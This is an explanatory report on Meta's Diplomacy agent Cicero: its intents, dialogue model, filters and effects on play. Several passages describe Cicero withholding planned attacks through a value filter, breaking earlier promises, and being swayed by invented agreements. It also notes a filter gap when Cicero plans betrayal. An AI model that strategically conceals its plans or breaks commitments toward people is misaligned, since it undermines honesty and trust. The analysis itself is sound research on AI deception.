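Besides removing bad moves, the piKL test let Cicero suggest moves that helped both sides. The prediction included low-λ players, who look for the best score, so it could give a high probability to a good move that the recipient had not mentioned. The imitation test was meant to keep the intent close to those the dialogue model had seen in training. If no action passed both tests, the planner used the imitation intent model's most likely action.

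An intent therefore combines the action Cicero currently plans to play with something closer to a proposal for the recipient. In the example, the intent has England supporting Cicero, although Cicero considers both staying put and attacking more likely for England. Someone who read only the intent could easily mistake the proposal for a prediction. They would also need the piKL probabilities to find out what Cicero expected.

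### Filling in later turns

The planner chose only the current turn's actions in an intent. It passed them to the imitation intent model, which filled in the later turns by generating the most likely continuation for both players. The team took this shortcut because later positions were uncertain and full planning would have taken time.

This makes the later orders weaker evidence of Cicero's plans. They are a prediction of what a human message would imply about the future, given the current actions. On the next turn, the planner started again from the new board and did not have to follow them. If an intent has Cicero attacking Italy next spring, the attack may help the dialogue model write a sensible message about the future, but the planner has not compared it with any alternatives.

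### How replies changed the plan

In one example from the paper, Cicero is playing France and is stuck in a fight with England. It has just proposed that they stop, so that England can concentrate on Russia and Cicero on Italy. Bakhtin and colleagues gave the planner three possible replies from England.

In one example, England agrees to leave the English Channel if Cicero's fleet returns to the North Atlantic. The planner then estimates an 85% chance that England will withdraw to the North Sea. Cicero plans to move its fleet back as agreed and starts moving its armies away from the coast.

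In another, England refuses, saying that Cicero has been fighting it all game and can't be trusted. The predicted chance of an English attack is now about 90%. Cicero keeps its armies on the coast and uses the fleet to attack Edinburgh.

In the remaining reply, England tries to exploit the offer. It agrees to leave the Channel, but only if Cicero moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland. Cicero plans to withdraw the fleet, which looks safe, but not the armies, because leaving both places would make it too vulnerable.

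The board is the same in all three cases, so the different plans must come from England's replies. A friendly reply changes the anchor policy, which changes the predicted moves for England and therefore the value of Cicero's own options. These are three hand-picked replies to one message, so they do not show how often Cicero interpreted a situation correctly.

Cicero judged a promise, in effect, by estimating how likely people are to keep such promises and whether this player would gain by breaking it. It had no separate lie detector during play. If England promised to leave the Channel but could take a French supply centre by staying, Cicero would predict that low-λ versions of England would stay. A lie was harder to anticipate when its benefit would appear only several turns later, in ways the value model had missed.

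A different danger was that another player could sway the anchor model by falsely claiming that Cicero had agreed to a move. In the supplement's example, the model gives a probability of about 94% that England will convoy an army to Norway. Russia, which would much prefer the army to go to Belgium, then thanks England for agreeing to send it there. England made no such agreement, but the model now gives Belgium 85%. The invented agreement messages were useful for labelling because the model has this same tendency to believe claims of agreement.

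The *Supplementary Materials* state that Cicero's planning "eliminates this weakness", but the formula for Cicero's own action suggests that a little of it remains. If Norway keeps the remaining 15% probability, the planner will still choose it when it is worth at least 0.0052 more than Belgium. If Norway's probability has fallen to 1%, the required difference is about 0.013. A false message can therefore change Cicero's choice when the two moves are nearly equal in value, but it shouldn't cause a serious blunder as long as the value model recognises the blunder and the better move remains on the list.

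The low λ that allows Cicero to abandon its own promises also protects it from agreements that other players invent. The anchor model cannot reliably distinguish a real agreement from an invented one, and the planner gives both little weight when choosing Cicero's action. Raising λ would make Cicero's actions follow its conversations more closely, including any invented agreements.

### When the plan changed

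The planner ran again after every message Cicero sent or received, so an intent was accurate only for a particular moment. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's creators, as saying that its messages match actions it "currently plans to take", but "sometimes it changes its mind". An honest message could become a broken commitment if, for example, a late message from Germany changed the plan after Cicero had described the old one to England.

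The planner had a limited role in deciding when Cicero spoke. A separate model, trained on the timing of human messages, determined whether Cicero wrote to each player, and it did not take the intents as input. This could have left Cicero silent when its plan depended on someone's help. The team therefore added a rule that Cicero would try to contact a player if its first intent of the turn had either of them supporting or convoying the other's units, or both attacking the same opponent. After the first two game years, the rule applied to at least one player on 65.5% of turns, but it accounted for less than about 16% of messages.

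The league's five-minute turns made replanning difficult. Cicero took 10 to 30 seconds to write a message, and in a busy negotiation another message could easily arrive in that time. If every new message had restarted the work, Cicero might never have replied. The team gave each of the six conversations its own machine with eight graphics processors, and used another machine to keep Cicero's orders up to date. The process for each conversation restarted only when the other player in that conversation sent a message.

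As a result, some messages relied on slightly outdated information. Suppose the process for England starts writing a message, and five seconds later Germany offers Cicero a better deal. The machine that handles Cicero's orders can switch to the new plan while the process for England finishes a message based on the old one, so parts of Cicero briefly work from different intents.

The team also saved time by reusing results. If no new message had arrived, Cicero could write several messages from the same intent. Once Cicero had sent a message that turn, the planner could also update its list of actions instead of building a new one. It sampled ten more actions for Cicero and for each player who had spoken since the last message, then rescored the whole list using the latest conversation. Anyone checking whether a league message matched Cicero's plan would therefore need the exact intent given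 to the dialogue model for that message, because the plan held elsewhere in the system at that moment could differ.

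## How the intent shaped the wording, and how closely messages followed it

After the planner chose an intent, the dialogue model put it into English. The model wrote the kind of message that people had written in similar circumstances, rather than following fixed rules for translating orders into sentences. The planned orders could therefore strongly influence the wording without fully controlling it.

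### How the dialogue model learned to use intents

Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Let x be the context of a message, z its intent and y_k its k-th token. For each human message in the training data, Bakhtin and colleagues adjusted the dialogue model to make this sum smaller:

loss = −Σ log p(y_k | x, z, earlier tokens), summed over the tokens of the message

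The loss falls when the model gives a higher probability to the words the person wrote, so training teaches the model to use the intent wherever it helps predict the next word. In the question "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?", a label containing A MUN - BUR makes "Burgundy" much easier to predict but hardly helps with "Can you".

*CTRL* (2019) had described a language model trained in a similar way, on texts that each began with a control code. Users could then choose a code to gain some control over what the model wrote. Cicero's control code was a list of orders, which came from the intent model's labels during training and from the planner during play.

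The *Supplementary Materials* include an equation that helps to explain what this change of source achieved:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, z) × p(z | x), summed over the possible intents z

p(z | x) describes which plans people tend to talk about in a given situation, and p(y | x, z) describes how they word a message about a particular plan. A model that only imitates people copies both. Cicero copied only the wording and used a planner to choose the plan, so it could propose better moves than people usually do and still sound like a person.

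### The other inputs

The intent was only one part of what the dialogue model read. The input also contained:

- the messages between the sender and all six other players;
- the positions of all units, the ownership of supply centres and the orders from earlier turns;
- the names of players who had voted for a draw, where the site made this public;
- the game's settings, such as its scoring system and the length of its turns;
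- the sender, the current turn and the time since the last message;
- a rating of the sender's skill from 1 to 5.

The rating worked as another control code. During play, Meta's team always set it to 5, which covered roughly the top fifth of players, so that the model would imitate good players. For the first message of each game, when there was no conversation to continue, they inserted two sample messages by Diplomacy experts into the history, and the model picked up their style. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs, participants preferred the messages written with these samples 73% of the time.

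Any of these inputs could affect the wording. A message to England might reflect something Germany had just told Cicero, even though the intent for that message contained only Cicero's and England's orders.

### Why a message could depart from its intent

Training penalised the model for predicting human messages badly, but not separately for contradicting the intent. The model therefore learned to rely on the intent only as much as it helped predict those messages. Many of the messages had little to do with anyone's orders, and some of the intent labels were wrong. If a long conversation had been about Belgium and the planner then switched to Burgundy, the model might still write about Belgium.

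Chance also affected how closely messages followed the intent, because the model drew each token at random from the most likely options. It used nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90% and discards the rest. Suppose the intent has Cicero supporting Germany into Burgundy, and the draft so far reads "I'll support you into". If the model gives Burgundy 85% and Belgium 10%, both stay in the set, and Cicero will offer support into the wrong place about 11% of the time. If the model gives Burgundy 90% or more, it is the only option left.

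Bakhtin and colleagues call their control over the model "imperfect", and Meta's announcement lists robustly aligning language models with specific intentions as an open problem.

### Turkey's request to Austria

The training example in which Turkey asks Austria for support into the Ionian Sea shows how the inputs overlap. The example is hypothetical, and a model wrote all its dialogue. In autumn 1902, Turkey has a fleet in the Aegean, and Italy has fleets in the Ionian Sea and the Eastern Mediterranean. The table compares the parts of Turkey's message with the intent and the other inputs.

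| Words in the message | Matching order in the intent | Other inputs that could explain the words |
|---|---|---|
| "i want you to support me" | F GRE S F AEG - ION | An Italian fleet holds the Ionian Sea, so Turkey needs help to dislodge it |
| "into the ION" | F AEG - ION | Turkey had already told Austria about this move |
| "i can't have italy in the AEG" | None | Both Italian fleets are next to the Aegean |

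The request for support most clearly comes from the intent. Turkey's earlier message announced the move to the Ionian Sea but didn't ask Austria to help, while the intent includes an order for the Austrian fleet in Greece to support the move. The destination could have come from either the intent or the conversation, and a single example cannot show which the model would have relied on.

The intent covers only Turkey's and Austria's orders, so the stated reason, the remark about Italy, must come from the board, the conversation or the model's general knowledge of how players argue. In Li and colleagues' categories, the message combines a game move with reasoning, and the intent supplies only the game move.

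Cicero's planner chose actions by comparing their expected scores, but it did not pass those scores to the dialogue model. When Cicero gave a reason for a request, the dialogue model had produced one that seemed to fit the situation, and it might have had nothing to do with the planner's calculation. The *Supplementary Materials* also report that the model was poor at explaining the reasoning behind complex sets of orders. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that their intents gave Cicero only limited control over explanations, questions and the strategic release of information.

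### Expert ratings in 126 situations

To measure the effect of the intents, Bakhtin and colleagues compared three versions of the dialogue model. One received only the conversation, another also received the game state, and the full version received the intent as well. Two Diplomacy experts rated messages from each version in 126 situations, with no filters applied to remove bad drafts. They judged whether each message fit the board, whether it fit the sender's plan, and whether it was notably better than what an average person would write.

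| Rating | Conversation only | With game state | With game state and intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent with the game state | 78 (61.90%) | 106 (84.13%) | 110 (87.30%) |
| Consistent with the plan | 96 (76.19%) | 105 (83.33%) | 117 (92.86%) |
| High quality | 26 (20.64%) | 37 (29.37%) | 47 (37.30%) |

The score of 92.86% for consistency with the plan looks less impressive given that a model that had never seen the plan scored 76.19%. Some of that model's messages were probably too vague to contradict any plan, and others may have matched because the plan was obvious. A message could be consistent with a plan without revealing it, so these ratings do not measure how often a reader could have worked out the plan from the message.

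With the intent, consistent messages rose from 105 to 117 and failures fell from 21 to nine. This gain of 9.5 percentage points is the best estimate of the intent's effect, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 17 points if the two sets of ratings are treated as independent samples. Both versions wrote messages for the same situations, so a paired comparison would be better, but it requires knowing how many failures the intent fixed and how many new ones it caused. Even in the least favourable case, where it fixed all 21 and caused nine others, a gain this large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. The intent therefore probably made messages more consistent with the plan, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

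Most of the improvement in consistency with the board came from adding the game state. Adding the intent produced only four more consistent messages, which could easily be chance. This only weakly supports one of Meta's reasons for using intents, to stop the model from discussing impossible moves. Adding the intent also produced ten more high-quality messages. That could also be chance, but the rise from 26 to 47 across all three versions is too large to dismiss as chance.

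Both experts co-wrote the paper. They knew that models had written the messages but not which version had written each one, so they could not easily have favoured the full version. They had also picked the 126 situations, from human games kept out of training, because they found them interesting. Such situations probably involve more detailed plans, which are easier to contradict. This may partly explain why the failure rate was 7% here, whereas experts found mismatches in only 20 of 1,013 messages from games that an early version of Cicero played against people. The comparison between versions is more trustworthy than any individual percentage.

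### What the fall in perplexity means

The researchers also measured perplexity on human messages held back from training. It was 8.02 for the version that read only the conversation, 7.94 with the game state and 7.70 with the intent as well. In the supplement, they call the last improvement substantial, but it looks small.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the natural logarithm turns it back into a loss:

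ln(7.94) − ln(7.70) ≈ 2.072 − 2.041 ≈ 0.03

The intent thus reduced the prediction loss by about 0.03 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) per token. This means the model gave human-written tokens a probability about 3% higher on average.

A small average improvement per token can include a large effect on a few words. Over a 20-token message, the improvement adds up to about 0.6 nats, which makes the message about 1.85 times as likely. If all of it came from one place name, the probability of that name might rise from 40% to 74% while the probabilities of the other 19 tokens stayed the same. The average also includes the many messages that mention no moves, and an intent can do little to help predict their wording.

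The ratings are some evidence that small changes in perplexity can matter. Adding the game state lowered log perplexity by only about 0.01 nats per token, yet the number of messages consistent with the board rose from 78 to 106. Most words in a message are the same whether or not it describes the board correctly, so the average over all tokens changes little.

Bakhtin and colleagues did not report which tokens became easier to predict with the intent, but research on other models suggests that the effect may not have been limited to the names of places and units. Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, compared pairs of texts that differed in only a few decisive words. Those words affected perplexity more than others did but did not account for all of the difference, and in two tests of grammar and word meaning they explained at most half of it.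 *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) found that, in almost all settings, more than 40% of tokens became easier to predict each time the preceding text available to a language model doubled in length. Cicero's intents could have had a similarly broad effect, since a planned attack may change a message's tone and length as well as the places it names.

One could check this by scoring every token in the held-back messages with and without the intent. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) uses a comparable measure, LongPPL, to study long texts. A reference model scores each token twice, once with the full text and once with only a nearby passage. LongPPL then counts only the tokens that are clearly easier to predict with the full text, excluding any that remain hard to predict. It gave unstable results for texts with fewer than ten such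 tokens, so a version for Diplomacy would have to pool many short messages.

The perplexity result is also partly circular. The intent model labelled each message after processing it, so the label contained information about the words the dialogue model had to predict. The lower perplexity is good evidence that the dialogue model used its labels, but it is not evidence that an intent chosen before the message exists, as in play, would predict the message equally well.

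### Changing only the intent

A more direct test is to keep the board and the conversation the same, change the intent, and see whether the message changes. This changes the input to a single model, whereas the expert ratings compared models with different training. Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the test with one position in which Cicero plays England. They gave the dialogue model three plans and, for each plan, report a message it wrote to each of three players.

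| England's plan | Message to France | Message to Germany | Message to Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convoy an army to Belgium with French and German support, and take Norway without antagonising Russia | Asks for support into Belgium | Asks for support for the convoy and predicts that France will fall | Asks how Germany will open, mentions a chance at Belgium and seeks help into Denmark next year |
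| Convoy an army to Norway and move into the Barents Sea against Russia | Asks what the plan is for Belgium | Announces both moves | Asks whether Russia minds an English army in Norway |
| Convoy an army to Norway and help France take Belgium before Germany can | Offers support into Belgium | Predicts three new German units unless France gets in the way | Identical to the message above |

The messages to France follow the plans closely. England asks for help when it wants Belgium for itself, offers help when it wants France to have it, and asks an open question when its plan does not involve Belgium. Since nothing else in the situation changed, the intent is the obvious explanation for the differences between the messages.

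The messages to Russia show that a message does not always reveal the plan behind it. Under both Norway plans, England asks, "Do you have a problem with me putting an army in Nwy?" The question fits both plans, but one also includes a hostile move into the Barents Sea, which England does not mention. Random sampling would rarely produce the same 22-word message twice, so the researchers may have fixed the random choices or printed one message twice by mistake.

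Similarly, when England plans to help France into Belgium, its message to Germany discusses Germany's prospects but leaves out England's own part in limiting them. Bakhtin and colleagues count all nine messages as consistent with the intended actions, and this one does not contradict England's orders, but Germany would learn very little about the plan from it.

The nine messages illustrate how intent can shape wording, but they all come from one position and can't measure how strong the effect is. The model can write different messages from the same intent, so some of the variation in the table could be chance. A larger test would need several messages for each intent, to check whether messages from different intents differ more than messages from the same one. It would also need positions drawn at random from real games, because the method may work unusually well in a hand-picked position.

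Changing one order in an intent at a time would show which orders affect the wording and which tend not to. Some intents should conflict with the earlier conversation, because when the two agree, it's unclear which one the model followed. Others should be hostile, because the model had few honest examples of those to learn from. The researchers would have to score the drafts before filtering, or the filters could make the dialogue model appear to follow intents more closely than it did.

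Readers who did not know the intents could then try to match each message to the plan behind it. With three plans, random guesses would be right a third of the time. If readers were right about 70% of the time, roughly 320 independent positions would be enough to estimate that rate to within five percentage points. Software could handle more messages but would make more mistakes. Wongkamjan and colleagues trained a program to extract moves from Diplomacy messages, which scored 66.6 out of 100 for agreement with human annotations. Errors unrelated to the intent would tend to make the plans look harder to tell apart than they are.

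Meta released Cicero's code, and Wongkamjan and colleagues have run the agent in their own games, so outside researchers could carry out such a test.

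## The checks between a draft and a sent message

The dialogue model sometimes wrote messages that didn't match its intent or the state of the board, so Cicero put its drafts through several filters before sending them. A nonsensical message could make Cicero lose an ally. It could also lead to more nonsense, because language models tend to imitate the style of their own earlier messages.

| Filter | Purpose: to stop drafts that... | Drafts rejected |
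|---|---|---|
| Nonsense ensemble | contain impossible moves, false claims about the game or contradictions | 53% in league games |
| Intent-correspondence filter | make Cicero's planned action look less likely | 19% in league games |
| Value filter | would probably lower Cicero's score | Three out of eight, in about 15% of cases |
| Simple rules | are repetitive, very short, offensive or off topic | 15.5% of 1,330 league drafts |

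A draft could fail more than one filter, so the percentages do not add up to a total.

The simple rules mostly caught short drafts and exact repeats. Cicero rejected a draft of fewer than 20 characters if it was the first message to that player that turn, or if the previous message was also that short. The rules also blocked about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "previous game". People often chat about these things during a game, but Cicero had no information about them and would have made something up.

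### Sixteen classifiers for nonsense

Many of the errors looked like normal Diplomacy talk. In *AutoReply* (Shi, Dinan and colleagues, 2022), experienced players labeled 5,885 messages from similar dialogue models playing against themselves and marked about 12% as nonsense. In one message, Germany told England that moving a fleet to the Helgoland Bight would let it take Belgium, although the move did not help. In another, Russia told Italy that it should have taken Marseilles when it had the chance, but Italy already held Marseilles.

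To train classifiers to spot such errors, Bakhtin and colleagues made a large supply of bad messages by corrupting good ones. Sometimes they swapped one name for another, changing "Move to Paris this turn" to "Move to Picardy this turn". They also blanked out half the words in a message and had a language model fill the gaps without access to the board or the conversation, which produced fluent text that was often wrong. Other corrupted messages targeted known weaknesses of the dialogue model, such as miscounting units, mishandling words like "won't" and giving bad reasons for a move.

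The team trained 16 classifiers to tell human messages from messages corrupted in different ways. Cicero rejected a draft if any classifier's nonsense score exceeded that classifier's threshold. In league games, no single classifier rejected more than 20% of the drafts, but together they rejected 53%, so Cicero had to write about two drafts on average for each one that passed.

Twelve of the classifiers also took the intent as input. If the intent has an army moving to Paris and the draft mentions Picardy, these classifiers can treat the mismatch as a sign of corruption. So the ensemble probably caught some drafts that departed from the plan, although this was not its main purpose.

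Bakhtin and colleagues found that the ensemble caught 83% of the nonsense in a set of 362 messages that experts had rated. However, it also rejected many sensible messages. In the larger set that they used to choose the thresholds, 348 of the 1,448 messages were nonsense. The ensemble caught 90% of the nonsense in that set but rejected 63% of all messages, including about 601 of the 1,100 sensible ones.

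Nonsense made up 24% of the messages before filtering and about 6% of those that passed. This result is probably too favourable, because the team had chosen the thresholds to suit that set of messages. If the ensemble rejected sensible messages at the same rate in the set of 362, it reduced the share of nonsense there from 27% to about 12%.

Such heavy filtering could have made Cicero's messages less informative, since a bland reply like "ok" is unlikely to contain a mistake. The team found that filtering reduced the median message length by 7.3%, and by only 1.7% among messages of at least 30 characters. The ensemble therefore did not strongly favour short messages, though length is only a rough guide to how much a message reveals about a plan.

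### Comparing a draft with the planned action

The intent-correspondence filter checked whether a draft fitted Cicero's planned action. It used a model that predicts orders to compute the probability of that action twice, first given the conversation so far and then as if Cicero had also sent the draft. If the probability fell by more than half a percentage point, Cicero rejected the draft.

Suppose Cicero plans to convoy an army to Norway, and the model gives Cicero's full planned action a probability of 30%. A draft announcing that the army will go to Belgium might lower that probability to 12%, so Cicero would reject the draft. A draft asking about the recipient's war with Turkey might leave the probability at 30%, so it would pass the check.

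The filter checked a draft only against Cicero's own planned action for the current turn, so a draft could contradict the recipient's part of the intent, or the forecast for later turns, and still pass.

The fixed threshold was also stricter for likely plans than for unlikely ones. A draft that lowered an action's probability from 40% to 39.4% would fail, although the change is almost meaningless. If the action started at 0.4%, its probability could not fall by half a percentage point, so even a flat denial would pass. Such low starting probabilities are plausible because an action is a complete set of orders, and a surprise attack looks unlikely after a friendly conversation. The filter may therefore have been weakest when Cicero was planning a betrayal.

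### How many mismatches the filter removed

To set the threshold, the team used 1,013 messages from five games that an early version of Cicero had played against people. Experts had found that 20 of these messages did not match their intents. The filter's AUC on this set was 78%, which means it ranks a random mismatched message as more suspicious than a random matching one 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

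At the chosen threshold, the filter caught 65% of the mismatches and rejected 24% of the other messages. Because mismatches were rare, most of the messages it rejected were sound:

| | Before filtering | Rejected | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched messages | 20 | 13 | 7 |
| Other messages | 993 | about 238 | about 755 |
| Share mismatched | 2.0% | 5.2% | 0.9% |

The filter cut the rate of mismatches by slightly more than half, but it also rejected about 18 good messages for each mismatch it caught. Cicero averaged about 130 messages a game in the league, so at the same rates the filter would reduce mismatched messages from two or three per game to about one.

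The main article gives 24% as the share of all messages rejected, while its supplement twice gives it as the share of sound messages rejected. The difference hardly matters here, because under the article's version the filter would have rejected about 230 sound messages instead of 238, and the final mismatch rate would still be about 0.9%.

A bigger concern is that the 65% comes from the same 20 mismatches the team used to set the threshold. The article calls these messages a test set, but a real test would need new ones, and the filter would probably do somewhat worse on them. Even without this problem, 13 out of 20 is consistent with a true catch rate from about 43% to 82%.

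In league games, the filter rejected 18.78% of drafts. The team did not report how many of those were real mismatches, so the fall from 2.0% to 0.9% is only an estimate of what the filter could do and was not measured on Cicero's league messages. In a December 2022 Reddit Q&A, a team member posting through the account MetaAI_Official described the filter as removing only "the most egregious cases".

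Losing so many sound messages may have done little harm. A Diplomacy expert reviewed the filter's decisions in five games that Cicero played against itself. Most of the rejected messages did not clearly contradict the intent, but the expert considered them bad dialogue or "generic waffle" and thought the conversation was better without them. The expert also found no case where blocking an inconsistent message hurt Cicero.

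Shi and colleagues' results suggest that searches for rare errors commonly produce this many false alarms. Their trained classifier caught 73% of the nonsense in a test set, but only a quarter of the messages it flagged were nonsense. They also tried using the dialogue model to check its own messages, by measuring the probability it gave to a confused reply such as "I don't understand". Meta's lie score, which it used to clean its training data, is based on the same idea. The best version of this check caught 51% of the nonsense, and 29% of the messages it flagged were nonsense.

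### Why experts found 2% in one set and 7% in another

The 2% mismatch rate is well below the 7% that experts found in the 126 hand-picked situations. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone, since the 95% confidence intervals (roughly 1% to 3% and 4% to 13%) don't overlap.

The choice of situations probably accounts for most of the gap. The 1,013 messages came from whole games, so they included greetings, short replies and other remarks that could hardly contradict a plan. If 30% of ordinary messages were specific enough to contradict a plan, and 7% of those did, the overall rate would be 2.1%.

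The samples also came from different versions of the system. The 126 drafts were unfiltered, whereas the 1,013 messages came from live games and may have passed whatever checks the early version had. The experts answered slightly different questions about them, judging whether each draft was consistent with the plan and whether each message contradicted its intent. The 7% is a better guide to how often the dialogue model failed when there was a detailed plan to discuss, while the 2% better indicates how often a reader would see such a failure in an ordinary game.

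### Keeping plans from the players they would hurt

A message that matched Cicero's plan could still be a mistake if it told the recipient that Cicero was about to attack. Bakhtin and colleagues call this information leakage. In *Strategic Games*, a recorded Stanford lecture, Noam Brown of the Cicero team described a case from early testing. Cicero, playing England, told France that it had hostile intentions and continued: "You must be wiped from the board. Please provide a croissant."

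The value filter addressed this problem. Cicero wrote eight drafts. For each one, the planner recalculated the anchor policy as if Cicero had sent that draft, then ran piKL again to predict what the recipient would do. The draft's value was the expected score of Cicero's planned action against that prediction. Announcing an attack would make the recipient more likely to defend, which would lower the attack's expected score and give the draft a low value.

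The filter was applied only when the choice of draft seemed to matter, meaning that the best and worst drafts differed in expected score by at least 0.007 (about 5% of an average player's score) or by a factor of at least 1.1. The second threshold made the filter more sensitive in weak positions. For a player with an expected score of 0.03, a difference of 0.003 was enough.

When a case met either condition, Cicero dropped the three drafts with the lowest values and picked one of the other five at random. The team had Cicero do this, rather than send the draft with the highest value, because they wanted to prevent the worst blunders without restricting the dialogue too much.

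To test the filter, Diplomacy experts compared accepted and rejected drafts in 127 scenarios. When they preferred one of the two, they chose the accepted draft 62% of the time, which is better than chance. The experts judged the messages themselves, so the result does not show how much the filter improved Cicero's scores.

### What the filters did to readability

When Cicero planned an attack, the value and intent-correspondence filters favored different messages. In an invented example, Cicero is about to attack England. Before Cicero drafts a message, the model gives the planned attack a probability of 10%.

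| Draft to England | Probability of the planned action after the draft | Cicero's expected score | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm moving on London this turn." | 60% | 0.14 | The value filter drops it |
| "I'll stay out of London." | 2% | 0.18 | The intent-correspondence filter rejects it |
| "Any news from Russia?" | 10% | 0.17 | It passes both filters |

The honest warning would ruin the attack, and the false promise contradicts it. The question about Russia passes the checks because it reveals nothing. Brown said in the lecture that the team wanted Cicero to send something bland or nothing at all in these situations, rather than an outright lie. In Popular Science's *Meta’s new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world* (2022), he also said that Cicero would sometimes "strategically leave out information", which raises the question of whether withholding a plan counts as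 deception.

As a result, the intent alone cannot fully explain a message. Suppose two of the eight drafts mention the attack on England. Cicero would mention the attack a quarter of the time if it chose at random from all eight, but never if the filter drops both. Someone who compared only the intent with the sent message might think the dialogue model had happened to write about something else, when Cicero had discarded the drafts that revealed the attack.

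An observer could tell the difference from a record of the rejected drafts and their estimated values. These are easy-to-read text and numbers, but the intent doesn't include them. They would matter most in the sensitive cases where the filter was active, which is also when an observer would most want to know why Cicero said what it did.

Meta had kept the game score out of the dialogue model's training, but the value filter let it influence which messages Cicero sent. The effect was limited, because dropping three of eight drafts raises the chance of sending any one of the others from 12.5% to 20%. The filter also did not affect the training of the model that wrote every draft. It could therefore make Cicero more evasive, but could not teach the model a private code.

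The same kind of calculation can help the person receiving a message. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used Cicero's value model to look for deceptive proposals in Diplomacy. Its program, CTRL-D, estimates how much the recipient would gain from accepting a proposal if the sender kept its word, how much the recipient would lose if the sender broke it, and how much the sender would gain by breaking it. A classifier combines these three numbers with the text of the message.

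On 1,000 messages from human games, 80 of which the senders had marked as lies, CTRL-D had a precision of 95%, so nearly all the messages it flagged were lies. Precision does not measure how many lies a detector misses. The method is also designed for proposals of specific moves, so it has nothing to evaluate in a bland question like the one about Russia.

### A contradiction that passed

Bakhtin and colleagues describe an error that all the filters missed. In a test game, Cicero played Austria and one of the researchers played Italy. Cicero asked whether Italy could move its army from Venice to Piedmont and bring another army from Apulia into Venice. Italy replied that this was already the plan. Later, Cicero wrote that it was "not a fan of the move to Venice" and asked whether Italy would hold there instead.

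Italy pointed out that the move had been Cicero's own suggestion, but agreed to hold in Venice and offered support into the Aegean. Cicero accepted the support and said all was well, without explaining why it had reversed its suggestion. Meta included the exchange in its announcement to show that the filters were imperfect.

The intent-correspondence filter was poorly suited to catching this error because it tested only whether a draft made Austria's planned action less likely, and the contradiction concerned Italy's orders. The nonsense ensemble had a better chance because its classifiers could compare a draft with earlier messages, but it also missed the contradiction.

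Both of Cicero's messages may have matched their intents, if the plan changed between them from a move into Venice to a hold there. The dialogue model would then have followed each plan correctly, and the fault would lie in the change of plan and the failure to acknowledge it. Or the intent may have stayed the same while the dialogue model contradicted it. The researchers published the conversation without the intents, so readers cannot tell which happened.

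## Whether intents and messages changed the course of games

Cicero's messages usually matched its plans, but it could have won through strong moves even if the messages only kept its neighbours friendly. Conversation helped it coordinate with other players to some extent. No experiment with Cicero changed only the intents, so how much they contributed to winning is unknown.

### Coordinated moves in the league

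If talk was useful, it should have helped players match their support orders to each other's moves. Bakhtin and colleagues counted the support orders in Cicero's 40 league games. They called a support order coordinated if the supported unit made the move the order was backing, and effective if replacing the order with a hold would have changed the result on the board.

The team then repeated the count with two other sets of orders for Cicero's units. One set contained the orders Cicero would have given at the start of each turn, before that turn's messages. The other came from Diplodocus, which takes no messages as input.

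| Source of the orders | Supports for other players, per game | Effective supports | Coordinated support moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero's final orders | 6.875 | 1.475 | 2.600 |
| Cicero at the start of the turn | 5.775 | 1.100 | 2.075 |
| Diplodocus | 7.375 | 0.975 | 1.575 |
| Human players | 6.921 | 1.721 | 3.514 |

Cicero's final orders produced 104 coordinated support moves over the 40 games, compared with 83 for its start-of-turn orders. This 25% increase closed about a third of the gap to human players. Diplodocus supported other players most often, but its support was the least likely to work because it had to guess what its neighbours would do.

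The comparison changes only Cicero's orders. Some of the other players had adapted their moves to Cicero's promises, which put the start-of-turn orders at a disadvantage. But those orders could still reflect conversations from earlier turns, so the figure of 2.075 probably includes some benefit from messages. Diplodocus also has a different planner, so its inability to read messages may not explain all of its lower score.

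The gain also combines the effects of sending and reading messages. A version of Cicero that wrote vague messages but read its neighbours' messages well might have made many of the same adjustments. The gain is therefore evidence that conversation helped, but it doesn't show whether intents did.

### Simulated games without intents

In simulations, Bakhtin and colleagues could remove parts of Cicero and see how its score changed. One agent played against six copies of another, 40 times as each of the seven powers, for 280 games in all. An agent equal to its opponents would score 14.3%. The opponents were either Ciceros or imitation agents, which copied strong human players when choosing their moves and the intents of their messages.

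| Version of Cicero | Score against six imitation agents | Score against six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 32.0% ± 1.7 | 14.3% |
| No intents and no filters | 35.5% ± 1.8 | 14.5% ± 1.1 |
| Intents, but no nonsense filters | 35.8% ± 1.8 | Not reported |
| Sends no messages | 13.7% ± 1.2 | Not reported |
| Sends no messages and ignores incoming ones | 10.8% ± 1.1 | 10.5% ± 1.0 |
| Sends about four times as many messages | 50.4% ± 1.9 | 15.7% ± 1.2 |
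| Four times as many messages, no intents | 52.0% ± 1.9 | Not reported |
| Value model trained only on human games | 25.8% ± 1.5 | 8.2% ± 0.8 |

Against imitation agents, Cicero scored slightly higher without intents. If the ± figures are standard errors, as their size suggests, a difference this large would arise by chance about 16% of the time. But the version without intents also had no filters, so it sent more messages. A version that kept the intents and lost only the nonsense filters scored 35.8%, almost the same as the version without intents. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of intents either, because the version with intents also kept the value and intent-correspondence filters.

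Against imitation agents, the number of messages affected scores far more than their content did. Sending about four times as many messages raised Cicero's score by 18 points and an imitation agent's score from 14.3% to 23.6%. Bakhtin and colleagues found that each version's score correlated almost perfectly with the number of messages it sent, and they saw no effect of content.

They trace this to a pattern in the human games. Allies write to each other often, so frequent friendly messages usually go with friendly moves. Imitation agents learn this association but not its cause, so they treat a talkative player as an ally even if the messages are worthless. Falsely claiming that a deal already exists exploits the same weakness.

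People may also respond to how much a player writes, and the league version of Cicero used the talkative setting. Of the eight tactics Li and colleagues studied in human games, talk about moves had the strongest correlation with supply-centre gains, at 0.24. However, all eight correlated positively with gains, and players who used any of them more also tended to write more. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of good proposals from that of frequent ones using records of human games.

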